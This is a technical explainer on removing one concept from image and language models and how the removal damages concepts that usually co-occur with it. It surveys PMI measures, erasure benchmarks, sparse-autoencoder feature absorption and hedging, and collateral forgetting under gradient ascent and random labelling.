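# Removing one of two concepts that usually appear together, and what happens to the other

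## What it means to remove one half of a pair

Concept removal techniques stop a trained AI model from producing or using one concept while leaving its other abilities in place. The concept might be nudity, a living painter's style, a celebrity's face or the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Developers use these techniques because retraining a large model without the unwanted material is very expensive, and outsiders often have no access to the training data. Removal becomes difficult when the unwanted concept usually appears next to something the developer wants to keep.

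The sun and the moon are such a pair. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates images from written prompts, produces a recognisable moon about 73% of the time when asked for one. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased "sun" from the model with five different methods, applied separately, and prompted each resulting version for a moon. An automatic classifier judged the share of recognisable moons, which fell to 70% after one method, 36% after another, and between those figures after the other three.

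In this case "sun" is the target, the concept to be removed, and "moon" is the partner, a concept that usually appears with the target and should stay. Two concepts co-occur when they appear in the same caption, image or passage of training data. The lost moons are collateral damage, which is any loss of ability on something the developer meant to keep, relative to a stated reference model (here, Stable Diffusion 1.4 before the erasure). The opposite failure, which researchers call leakage, happens when the target or information about it comes back.

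### How strongly two concepts go together

A count of shared captions is a poor guide to how closely two concepts belong together, because common words meet often by accident. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. Robert Fano introduced the measure in 1961 under a slightly different name, and Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, applied it to pairs of words. For two concepts a and b,

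PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ]

where p(a) is the share of captions that contain a, p(b) the share that contain b, and p(a, b) the share that contain both. If the two concepts were independent, p(a, b) would equal p(a) p(b), the fraction would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. A positive value means that they meet more often than chance would produce.

Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 captions. The word "cup" appears in 20,000 of them, "saucer" in 1,000, and both words in 800. If the two words appeared independently, we would expect to find both in 0.02 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 20 captions. The actual count of 800 is 40 times as high, so the PMI is log 40, or about 3.7 with natural logarithms.

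PMI has the same value whichever concept comes first, so it can't show which concept is more likely to appear without the other. In this collection, 80% of the saucer captions also mention a cup, but only 4% of the cup captions mention a saucer. Deleting every caption with the word "cup" would leave 200 of the 1,000 saucer captions, while deleting every caption with "saucer" would leave 19,200 of the 20,000 cup captions. Most removal methods don't touch the captions, but the counts still indicate how much of a model's training on saucers also included cups. Removing cups should therefore affect saucers more than removing saucers affects cups.

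The measure is also biased towards rare words. Two words that appear in ten captions each, always the same ten, would appear together 100,000 times as often as expected by chance in this collection, even though the evidence is only ten captions. Researchers therefore tend to set a minimum word frequency. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, computed PMI for LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million images with captions, and kept only words that occur more than 10,000 times, which left 21,718. They treat the words of a caption as a proxy for the things in the image. This is workable, but it misses things that captions leave out. A person who captions a photograph "antique saucer" may not mention the cup standing on it.

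### Relations that resemble pairing

Concepts that often appear together are not necessarily similar. In WordSim-353, long the most popular set of human ratings for testing whether software captures similarity of meaning, "coffee" and "cup" score as more similar than "car" and "train". Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) objected in *SimLex-999* that a hot drink and a solid container have almost nothing in common. They call the relation between coffee and cup "association", and the relation between cup and mug "similarity". A cat and a tiger are similar in this sense because they share a body plan, fur and whiskers, though few captions mention both. If erasing "cat" also degrades images of tigers, the likely cause is shared appearance, and co-occurrence may have little to do with it.

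Synonyms are the most similar concepts, and they need the opposite treatment from partners. A developer who removes "cup" presumably wants "mug" removed too, since users could otherwise get their cups by changing one word. Synonyms don't necessarily appear together often. Hill and colleagues give the example of "camel" and "dromedary", which seem alike in meaning but not strongly associated.

When one concept is a category that includes the other, removing the category should also remove its members. Removing "fish" should therefore remove goldfish, but removing "goldfish" should leave all other fish intact. Text-to-image models do not reliably behave this way after erasure. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "car" left "red car" intact, while erasing "red car" affected "red bus". Amara and colleagues have a test category for "subset-superset"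 relations, but most of its pairs are two members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppy, and are closer to examples of visual similarity.

Some pairs go together because of what the words mean. Nudity requires a person, or at least a body, so every image of nudity also shows one, and no change to the training data could alter that. People, however, can appear without nudity. It is therefore coherent to ask for a model that generates people but never nudity, and incoherent to ask for one that generates nudity but never people. *Co-occurring Associated REtained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that existing methods often fail to remove nudity while keeping people. After three of them had erased nudity from a diffusion model, the prompt "A person" failed to produce a person. The paper sorts whatever accompanies a target into harmful co-occurrences,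 which should be removed with it, and benign ones, which should stay. For nudity, "naked" is harmful and "person" is benign. For the style of Van Gogh, "Vincent" is harmful and "stars" is benign.

These relations overlap in practice. Hill and colleagues compared a dictionary-based similarity score with the strength of association in a large database of people's responses to cue words. The two measures correlated at 0.65, but more than 10% of the associated pairs had a very low similarity score, including "refrigerator" and "food". Psychologists make the same distinction between taxonomic relations, which rest on shared features or categories (car and truck), and thematic ones, which rest on shared events (car and gasoline). Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming*, recorded brain activity in a small sample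 of 19 students. Judging by an electrical signal called the N400, a thematic pair such as Boeing and suitcase eased the processing of the second word, while a taxonomic pair such as Boeing and helicopter did not differ from an unrelated one. Their preparatory ratings may be more informative here, because the pairs chosen for being taxonomic still scored 4.32 on a seven-point scale of thematic relatedness, compared with 5.07 for the thematic pairs.

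Concepts linked only by habitual pairing are thus hard to find. The sun and the moon, the opening example, appear together in captions, but both are also bright discs in the sky, so the loss of the moons may be partly due to that likeness. The same doubt applies to cat and dog and to pen and pencil, which Amara and colleagues also list as pairs. Lock and key, or cup and saucer, make cleaner tests. *GrOCE* (2025), which proposes an erasure method for image generators, represents similarity, hierarchy and co-occurrence as separate kinds of link between concepts, and the same distinction is useful when reading the experiments.

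### How the two kinds of model work

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. A text encoder first turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. At each step, a second network, the noise predictor, uses the prompt's vectors to estimate which part of the current image is noise, and the program removes some of it.

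Training teaches the noise predictor this skill by spoiling real images on purpose. The training program adds known noise ε to a compressed version of an image, giving z_t, where t indicates how far the spoiling has gone. The network receives z_t and the caption p, and training adjusts its weights θ (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the average squared error

‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t | p) ‖²

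as small as possible. Here ε_θ(z_t | p) is the network's estimate of the noise.

The words affect the image through cross-attention. Each region of the image produces a vector called a query, and each token produces a key and a value. The better a query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value is added to the region. The same weight matrices compute the keys and values for every word, so a change to these matrices that alters what "cup" contributes will also alter what "saucer" contributes, to the extent that their vectors point in similar directions. This overlap between internal representations is called entanglement. Kim and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation of the damage, that CLIP places co-occurring concepts in overlapping regions, but they do not test this directly.

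A language model such as Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, also turns tokens into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. The model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because training left the weights at values that make "Paris" probable after those words, not because it looks up the answer in a table of facts. The same weights also contribute to many other answers.

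### Three families of removal

Concept erasure is any change to a trained model, or to its internal representations, after which the model no longer produces or encodes a concept. The methods fall into three families.

Unlearning trains a model further so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The developer supplies a forget set, which is used to remove the target, and usually a retain set, which is used to protect everything else. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the goal for image generators as minimising L_rm + λ L_reg. The first term changes the output for the unwanted concept, the second keeps the output for benign concepts steady, and λ sets the balance between them. The other concept in a pair has no explicit protection if it appears in neither term.

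Model editing changes only a selected part of the weights. In a language model, an edit is usually meant to change the model's answer about a particular fact. In an image generator, the edit often changes the cross-attention matrices, where a formula can give the new weights directly, without lengthy training. Amara and colleagues measured about four seconds on one A100 graphics processor for UCE, an editing method of this type, compared with about 53 minutes for ESD, which retrains the model to steer away from the target.

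Projection changes the vectors inside the model. If a direction u of length 1 represents the target, projection replaces each vector x with x − (x · u) u, which removes the part of x that lies along u. This also removes any part of the partner that lies along u. When projection runs as an extra step at the time of use, anyone with an open copy of the model can switch it off, a weakness that Ren and colleagues point out for run-time methods in general.

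### Four kinds of prompt

A removal succeeds only if the model responds correctly to four kinds of prompt. The examples below are for an image generator from which a developer has removed "cup".

| Prompt | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | "a cup" | No cup |
| Partner alone | "a saucer" | A saucer as good as before, with no cup on it |
| Both together | "a cup on a saucer" | A saucer and no cup |
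| Neither | "a dog on a lawn" | A dog on a lawn, as before |

When the target concept comes up without its partner, it is an open question what should appear in its place. A language model could refuse or make something up, and in *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) consider it unsettled which is better.

Prompting for the saucer alone tests more than whether the model can still draw a saucer. If the original model tended to add a cup unasked, as the caption counts above suggest, then a correct image must differ from the original one by showing the saucer without the cup. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) uses prompts of this kind on versions of Stable Diffusion after unlearning, deleting the explicit word so that "a naked man" becomes "a man".

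A prompt that names both concepts shows whether a method can remove one and keep the other in the same image. After a method called SDD had removed Ironman from Stable Diffusion, Ren and colleagues prompted the model for Ironman watching fireworks by a lake at night. Both Ironman and the fireworks were missing from the result. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) uses the term "selective alignment" for the ability to leave out only the target and render every other detail in the prompt. It tests this by asking a second model whether each item appears in the image.

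Thaker and colleagues built the equivalent for language models from TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors that comes with a Llama-2-7B model trained on them. In one prompt, they asked for the names of two authors, Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should have unlearned, and Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should have kept. A model that had never trained on Abilov answered the first question wrongly and the second correctly, which is the desired behaviour. One unlearned model refused the whole request, and another answered both questions correctly.

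Tests that use neither concept are the easiest to pass and provide the least information about the partner, yet they make up much of the usual evidence. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models and found that 82% evaluated with separate forget and retain questions. In the popular benchmarks, the retain questions have little to do with the target. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such a clean separation makes the results look better than they are.

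Some questions do not fit any of the four kinds. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale et al., 2025) considers how a model without knowledge of bioweapons should respond when asked whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon, and the paper treats the correct response as ambiguous. A plain medical answer seems better, since it reveals nothing about weapons, but whoever builds a benchmark has to decide which response is correct before scoring a model on the question.

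## How training data ties paired concepts together

A trained model may depend on the target to handle the partner before a developer removes anything. If it uses some of what it learned about cups to handle saucers, then some of the damage from removing cups comes from the training data, whichever removal method the developer picks.

### Recognition in unusual company

Qu and Xie tested whether CLIP recognises an object less reliably when it appears beside something that rarely shares a caption with it. They sampled 200,000 word pairs from LAION-400M, each made up of a class from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and an accessory. The pairs covered the whole range of PMI and included some that never share a caption. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a caption for each pair, such as one that put a chicken pot pie on top of a colourful chart, and an image generator,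 Flux.1-dev, turned the caption into a picture.

CLIP then had to name the ImageNet object. A program turns each class name into a caption such as "a photo of a muffin", computes a vector for each caption, and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. This CLIP model was trained on LAION-400M, so the PMI values described its own training data. Accuracy correlated with the PMI of the pair at 0.97, and it was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. A correlation that high must describe averages over many images, since CLIP's answer to a single image is either right or wrong. With PMI averaged over all the word pairs in a caption, the correlation was 0.99 and the gap 18 points, so the rest of the scene matters too. The rarity of the individual words can't easily explain these results, because PMI already corrects for it.

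Across four CLIP models trained on the same captions, the gap shrank only slightly as model size increased, from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

Flux.1-dev may draw an object badly in unfamiliar surroundings, so errors on generated images could come from the pictures rather than from CLIP. Qu and Xie therefore ran a second test on real ImageNet photographs. They pasted a small picture of an accessory, at most 10% of the size of the photograph, at a random position. The main object was always real, and unlikely accessories covered no more of it than likely ones. Accuracy still correlated with PMI, at 0.75, with a gap of 10 points.

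Further training on pasted images cut that gap to 1 point on new pasted images but hardly changed the correlation on the generated ones. The dependence also passes to systems built on CLIP. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about pictures using CLIP's image vectors, had a 15-point gap on open-ended questions from a standard test. When the correct answer was "yes", it also answered "yes" more often if the words in the question tend to appear together. This bias matters when such models judge images after a removal.

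CLIP therefore recognises an object less well without the objects that usually appear with it. But the images in both tests always contained some other object, so they are more like a picture of a saucer next to a rifle than a picture of a saucer alone. The unexpected object may itself make recognition worse, beyond the effect of the expected one being absent.

### A tea cup of iced coke

Image generators make a related mistake when they add an unrequested object that usually appears with something in the prompt. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave several generators the prompt "a tea cup of iced coke". SDXL (a later and larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.4), Midjourney and DALL·E 3 all drew the coke in a glass instead of a tea cup. The researchers call this latent concept misalignment.

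To find more cases, the researchers picked 50 troublesome pairs by hand and had GPT-3.5 propose others of the same kind, such as animals in the wrong habitat or a local dish in a foreign city. This gave 499 pairs. GPT-3.5 wrote five prompts for each pair, the generators produced four images per prompt, and people checked the images. For 272 pairs, none of the 20 images was correct. The researchers classed 173 of these as latent concept misalignment and the rest as ordinary failures, in which one requested object crowds out another. Because they selected these 272 pairs for failing, the score of 0 out of 20 does not indicate how often generators fail on unusual pairs in general.

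The remedy was to give SDXL only the concept that tends to go missing (the tea cup) in the early denoising steps, and then the full prompt. A program scored the finished images and adjusted when to switch. More than half of the 173 pairs now produced at least one correct image. SDXL could evidently draw these combinations, but including the words for the drink from the start pulled the image towards a glass. In July 2024, the newest versions of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, along with Stable Diffusion 3, still did poorly on the tea cup with a plain prompt, although elaborate prompts written by GPT-4 helped DALL·E 3.

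Suppose a developer removes the target concept "glass" from SDXL, which usually draws the partner concept, "iced coke", in a glass. The model might then draw the coke in another container, or it might draw a worse coke. Zhao and colleagues did not test this removal. They also attribute the misplaced glass to co-occurrence in the training data without counting captions, so the explanation is plausible but untested for their 173 pairs.

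### Facts whose words appear together

In a language model, the paired concepts can be two things linked by a fact, such as France and its capital, Paris. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines whether how often the two appear together in the training data predicts how simply the model represents the fact.

"Simply" has an exact meaning here. Let s be the vector for the subject (France) in a middle layer, and let o be the final vector from which the model predicts the object (Paris). Many layers of non-linear computation lie between the two. For some relations, though, a single matrix W and a single vector b give a good approximation for almost every subject:

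o ≈ W s + b

The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, using the rate at which o changes as s changes. They then tested the approximation by using it to edit vectors. If the approximation is good, they can use it to alter the vector for Miles Davis so that the model outputs "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that succeed.

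The researchers searched about two trillion tokens of training text for some 10,000 subjects and objects, and counted each time two of them appeared in the same training sequence. They studied OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, and GPT-J, which has six billion weights. In the OLMo models, causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appear together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality rose above 0.9 once the subjects and objects of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference, since relations that passed the threshold early also had high causality scores early.

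These figures describe whole relations, with counts averaged over all their facts, and are much less informative about any single pair. When Merullo and colleagues tried to work backwards to estimate how often a particular subject and object had appeared together, they barely beat a method that always guesses the average. A model can also recall facts that it does not represent in this simple way. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but the causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation appear together about 21 times on average in the training text.

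The intervention shows that changing the subject's vector can change which object the model names. Such a change may help break one association, but it could also disturb others, because the same W and b fit nearly every subject in the relation. W and b approximate the combined effect of many layers and are not parts of the model itself, so a developer cannot simply delete them. The study did not measure how editing one fact affects the others.

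### Why the vectors overlap

The link between counts and vectors is clearest in word embedding models, such as word2vec, which assign one vector to each word and learn only from which words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result that these models approximate a table with the entries

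M(i, j) = ( P(i, j) − P(i) P(j) ) / ( ½ ( P(i, j) + P(i) P(j) ) )

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear close together. Given enough dimensions, and some simplifying assumptions, the dot product of the two words' vectors equals M(i, j). Like PMI, it is positive for words that meet more often than chance.

M is close to PMI for weakly associated words but never exceeds 2. In the earlier example, "cup" and "saucer" appear together 40 times as often as they would by chance, so M is 1.9 and the PMI is 3.7. A positive dot product means part of the saucer vector lies along the cup vector, and projecting out "cup" would delete that part.

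Words that appear together in a text may be adjacent or some distance apart, and measures of co-occurrence treat that distance differently. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) counts pairs of nouns in Wikipedia after deleting all the other words, and gives immediate neighbours 16 times the weight of nouns 16 places apart. A pair can therefore score high on this measure but lower on another, such as Merullo and colleagues' count of shared training sequences.

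Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, built a small network in which they could watch one word depend on others. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it. The input is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each word i has a direction w_i in the compressed space, and the network restores its value f_i as

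ReLU( ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

where the sum runs over all other words j, b_i is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the word's own signal. The sum is interference from the other words, which earlier theory treated mostly as noise for the network to suppress.

With realistic text, much of the interference was useful. The network represents "December" in partly the same direction as "Christmas", so the presence of "December" helps it reconstruct "Christmas". "Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network explained more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" was present in ordinary text, but almost none when "Beatles" was the only word in the input. The surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. Removing those words therefore made the network much worse at reconstructing "Beatles", even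 though the researchers changed only the input and not the network's weights.

How much the directions overlap also depends on how many dimensions the network has for its features. When Prieto and colleagues compressed the 10,000 words into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters. With 800 dimensions the clusters were looser, but they became distinct again when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training. In a smaller experiment with 12 features and 12 dimensions, each feature got its own direction. The directions for the same pair of concepts may therefore overlap in one model and be nearly separate in another, even with identical training data.

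*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which reflects real structure in the data. Interference between cup and saucer would be structural. The paper also states that modifying one of several features that share directions "inevitably perturbs others". That holds for a change along a shared direction. Someone making a more careful edit might look for a part of the target that its partner does not share.

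### Features that merge in a sparse autoencoder

Developers can look for such a part with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits a model's internal activity into separate features. Unlike the compressing autoencoder above, an SAE usually has more internal units, called latents, than its input has dimensions, and only a few of them should be active at once. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up one direction per active latent to rebuild the original vector. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents. Ideally, each latent would stand for one concept, and a developer could remove "cup" by setting the cup latent to zero.

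Absorption and hedging prevent a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from cleanly separating correlated concepts into their own latents. In absorption, the latent for a specific concept also encodes the direction of a more general concept that always accompanies it, and the general concept's own latent doesn't activate in those cases. In hedging, an SAE with too few latents for all the concepts mixes part of one concept into the latent for another.

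Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated absorption with artificial data. They created four features with perpendicular directions and gave an SAE four latents to represent them. One feature was active in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, still in 5% of inputs. The latent for the common feature switched off whenever that rare feature was present, and the latent for the rare feature added both directions to the output.

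The penalty on activity explains why. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The SAE rebuilds its input perfectly at every value of δ, but the average activity of the two latents is

p_both (2 − δ) + p_alone

where p_both is the probability that the two features occur together and p_alone the probability that the common one occurs without the other. In the artificial data these are 0.05 and 0.20. Average activity therefore falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, and training favours the merged solution.

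The pairing need not be perfect. In a variant where the rarer feature appeared on its own 5% of the time, the common feature's latent still responded when both features were present, but with a strength of 0.67, compared with 1.00 when the common feature was alone. The experiment did not cover looser pairs, such as the cups and saucers in the invented caption collection, where saucers appear without cups 20% of the time.

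Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. One SAE latent responds to words that begin with S, but not to "short", which has its own latent. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model's prediction of S as the first letter of "short" weakened far more than when they switched off any other latent. This effect disappeared after they removed the "begins with S" direction from the "short" latent, so that latent had been carrying both concepts.

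If the target is "short" and the partner is "begins with S", switching off the target's latent damages the partner only where the two occur together. Other words that begin with S keep their own latent. Reversing the roles causes leakage, because switching off the "begins with S" latent leaves that information in place for "short".

A weak association between two concepts can cause hedging, even when neither concept includes the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, the first active in 25% of inputs and the second in 20%. When the features occurred independently, the latent represented only the first. The researchers then changed the second feature so that it appeared in 20% of the inputs that contained the first and 10% of the others. The latent now included some of the second feature, unless the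 penalty on activity was high. In this second setup, the features occurred together only 1.6 times as often as they would by chance, a PMI of about 0.5.

The squared error causes this mixing, as a small calculation shows. In another of their cases, the first feature (the target) appears alone in 30% of inputs, it appears with the second feature (the partner) in 10%, and neither appears in the remaining 60%.

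- A latent that points exactly along the target rebuilds the target perfectly but misses the partner completely. Its average squared error is 0.10.
- A latent tilted about 17 degrees towards the partner makes a small squared error on the target alone (about 0.08), but it cuts the error on the two together from 1 to about 0.45. Its average squared error is about 0.07.

Training therefore produces the tilted latent. Switching it off subtracts its entire contribution from the vector and leaves the rest unchanged. When both concepts are present, this removes the target along with about 36% of the partner's signal. If the partner later appeared alone, which never happens in this artificial data, it would lose about 8% of its signal.

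With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features despite their correlation. Real SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has concepts. To measure hedging in practice, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and kept training. Old latents that had contained parts of the concepts the new ones learned should then lose those parts, and they did. In one example, a new latent came to represent links to style sheets in web pages, and an older latent for links in general lost part of that direction. Hedging fell steeply as SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero.

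Adding latents does not fully solve the problem, because absorption gets worse as an SAE grows. *Feature Hedging* proposes a nested design that balances hedging against absorption. The researchers tested it by switching off the latents for one class of text and checking whether classifiers for the other classes still worked, which is close to testing what happens to one concept when its partner is removed. A moderate setting worked best in this test, but a stronger one worked best in a similar test, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

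In all of these artificial examples, the true features were perpendicular, so an ideal edit could have removed one without affecting the other. The tool caused all of the damage. Prieto and colleagues found a different problem, in which the network's own directions overlapped. A developer who switches off a "cup" latent and also loses some of the saucer concept may be seeing either effect or both.

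### From correlation to removal

None of these experiments removed a concept from a model's weights and checked whether the damage to its partner increased with the pair's PMI. Most also compared pairs that already differed in how often they appeared together in the data. Pairs that often appear together may differ from other pairs in other ways too. For instance, they may belong to simpler scenes, or people may write about them more clearly.

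Word vectors for the months of the year form a circle, with neighbouring months side by side. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from their table of Wikipedia counts, which covered 25,000 words, and recomputed the vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. In the remaining counts, December appears near "ski" and August near "beach", and many such seasonal words together are enough to order the months. Karkada and colleagues conclude that the geometry is a collective effect of many words.

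"Cup" and "saucer" probably both appear often with "tea", "spoon" and "kettle" in the training data. These shared associations would make the two concepts harder to separate by filtering the data, because their vectors could still overlap after someone deleted every caption that mentions both. But they could also reduce the damage to "saucer" when only "cup" is removed, because "saucer" would still be linked to the other words.

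Co-occurrence may also matter less as training goes on. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) followed small models as they learned to connect words with tokens representing things in the surroundings. Co-occurrence accounted for much of the early progress in Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, but later improvements diverged from the co-occurrence counts. LSTMs, an older type of network, followed the counts more and more closely and made little progress.

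A controlled experiment would compare pairs of concepts that match in visual similarity and word frequency but differ in PMI. It would remove one concept from each pair by the same method and measure the effect on the other. A stronger version would train several models from scratch, varying how often the two concepts appear together in the captions. Without such a comparison, a high PMI is a good reason to test the other concept after a removal, but researchers can't use it to predict how much of that concept will be lost.

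## Why training a model to forget one thing changes its neighbours

When the target concept and its partner have overlapping representations, unlearning the target also changes the model's output for the partner. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, calculated the size of this change for two common unlearning methods and found that the damage concentrates on examples whose representations resemble those of the forgotten ones. They call this localized collateral forgetting. They define damage relative to a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples, so losses that retraining would also cause do not count.

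### Gradient ascent and random labelling

Ordinary training repeatedly moves the weights θ in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the model's error on its training examples. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the examples to be forgotten. For a forgotten example with input x_f and correct answer y_f, each step is

θ ← θ + η ∇ℓ(θ; x_f, y_f)

where ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Each step makes the model worse at the forgotten example.

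Random labelling trains the model in the normal direction but replaces the correct answers for the examples to be forgotten with random ones. In Dolgova and Stich's analysis, the program draws new answers at every step, so it might label a picture of a cup as a dog at one step and a road at the next. Developers can combine either method with ordinary training on the retain set.

### One forgotten example

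The simplest case is linear regression, where the model's prediction is the dot product θ · x of its weights θ and the example's vector x. With squared error as the loss, a step of gradient ascent on the example to be forgotten, x_f, adds a multiple of x_f to the weights. The prediction for any other example x_q then changes by the same multiple of x_q · x_f, so it does not change if the two vectors are perpendicular.

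The steps also get larger, because each one multiplies the error on the forgotten example by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², and a larger error produces a larger step. Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the result after T steps. The expected squared error on a kept example exceeds that of the retrained model by approximately

(x_q · x_f)² · c · σ², with c = ( ((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖² )²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training answers. The factor c is the same for every kept example, and the approximation improves as the training set grows.

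For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. A kept example with a cosine of 0.8 has a squared dot product of 0.64, and one with a cosine of 0.2 has 0.04. The damage to the first example is therefore 16 times as large, although its cosine is only four times as high. A cosine of −0.8 would do as much damage as 0.8, because squaring removes the sign.

Taking more steps leaves this ratio unchanged but greatly increases the total damage. With a step size of 0.01, 50 steps give an excess error of about 1.8σ² for the closer example and 0.11σ² for the more distant one. After 100 steps the figures are 25σ² and 1.6σ², so the distant example is almost as badly damaged as the closer one was at 50 steps. Low similarity to the forgotten example offers little protection if gradient ascent runs for long enough or with large enough steps. *UNO* (2025) reports an extreme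 case in an image generator trained on handwritten digits. After 49 steps of gradient ascent against the digit 1, the generator could no longer produce 1s or any other digit.

Retraining with one example left out would barely affect the other examples in this setting, because the change in expected error shrinks with the square of the number of training examples. Nearly all of the excess error therefore comes from gradient ascent, not from the missing data.

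### Many forgotten examples

A concept such as "cup" involves many examples, and a partner may overlap a little with each of them. Proposition 3.2 covers this case for random labelling in logistic regression. The model converts a score θ · x, called a logit, into a probability, and a logit of 0 gives 50%. The proposition assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples and that no example's vector is a combination of the others, so the model can fit every training example exactly.

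If training does not also shrink the weights, the logit of a kept example differs from its retrained value by

α · (change in the logits of the forgotten examples)

Here α is a list of numbers, one for each forgotten example. Multiplying each forgotten vector by its number and adding the results gives the projection of x_q onto the span of the forgotten vectors. The span is the set of all sums of multiples of those vectors, and the projection is the point in it closest to x_q.

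Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph shows crockery, and a developer wants it to forget two photographs of cups. The cups' vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. A kept photograph of a saucer has a cosine of 0.6 with one cup and 0.5 with the other, so α is (0.6, 0.5). Random labelling lowers each cup's logit from 3 to 1, so the classifier's probability that it is crockery falls from 95% to 73%. The saucer's logit falls by 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2. If it also started at 3, the saucer's probability falls from 95% to 69%, which is lower than the cups' 73%.

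The saucer was only moderately similar to each cup, but most of its vector lay in the span of the two. If one cup's logit had risen while the other's fell, their effects on the saucer would have partly cancelled. A partner's projection onto the span of the trained concepts therefore measures how exposed it is to changes in them, but cannot predict the damage by itself.

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, also pulls all the logits towards zero. If random labelling with weight decay continues until training converges, the expected logit is 0 for every input. Dolgova and Stich note that developers usually stop after a few passes through the data.

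### What further training can repair

Developers often try to limit the damage by training on the retain set at the same time. Proposition 3.3 covers the most favourable case, in which random labelling runs alongside correct training on every kept example. As weight decay approaches zero, the logit for each kept example approaches the value it would have after retraining, but the logits for new examples may not.

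The vector of a new example may combine a part built from kept examples with a part built from forgotten ones. In that case,

logit after unlearning = logit after retraining − θ_retrain · (forgotten part)

where θ_retrain is the retrained model's weights. Training has fixed the logits of the kept examples at their correct values and those of the forgotten examples at 0, and a new example gets a mixture of the two. Suppose the retrained classifier would give a forgotten cup a logit of 2, and the vector of a new saucer photograph includes 0.5 times the cup's vector. The saucer's logit ends up 1 too low. If it should have been 1.5, the probability of crockery falls from 82% to 62%.

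A developer who removes "cup" from an image generator might try to protect "saucer" by adding "a saucer" and "a blue saucer on a table" to the retain set. If the result carries over to image generators, both prompts could work perfectly while "an antique saucer by a window" gives worse images. Testing with the protected prompts would miss the damage, so the developer should keep some saucer prompts out of training and use them only for testing. The proposition also assumes that the developer trains on all the kept data, and a short list is far from that. A more varied list should help, because it leaves less of a new prompt's vector to be built from forgotten examples.

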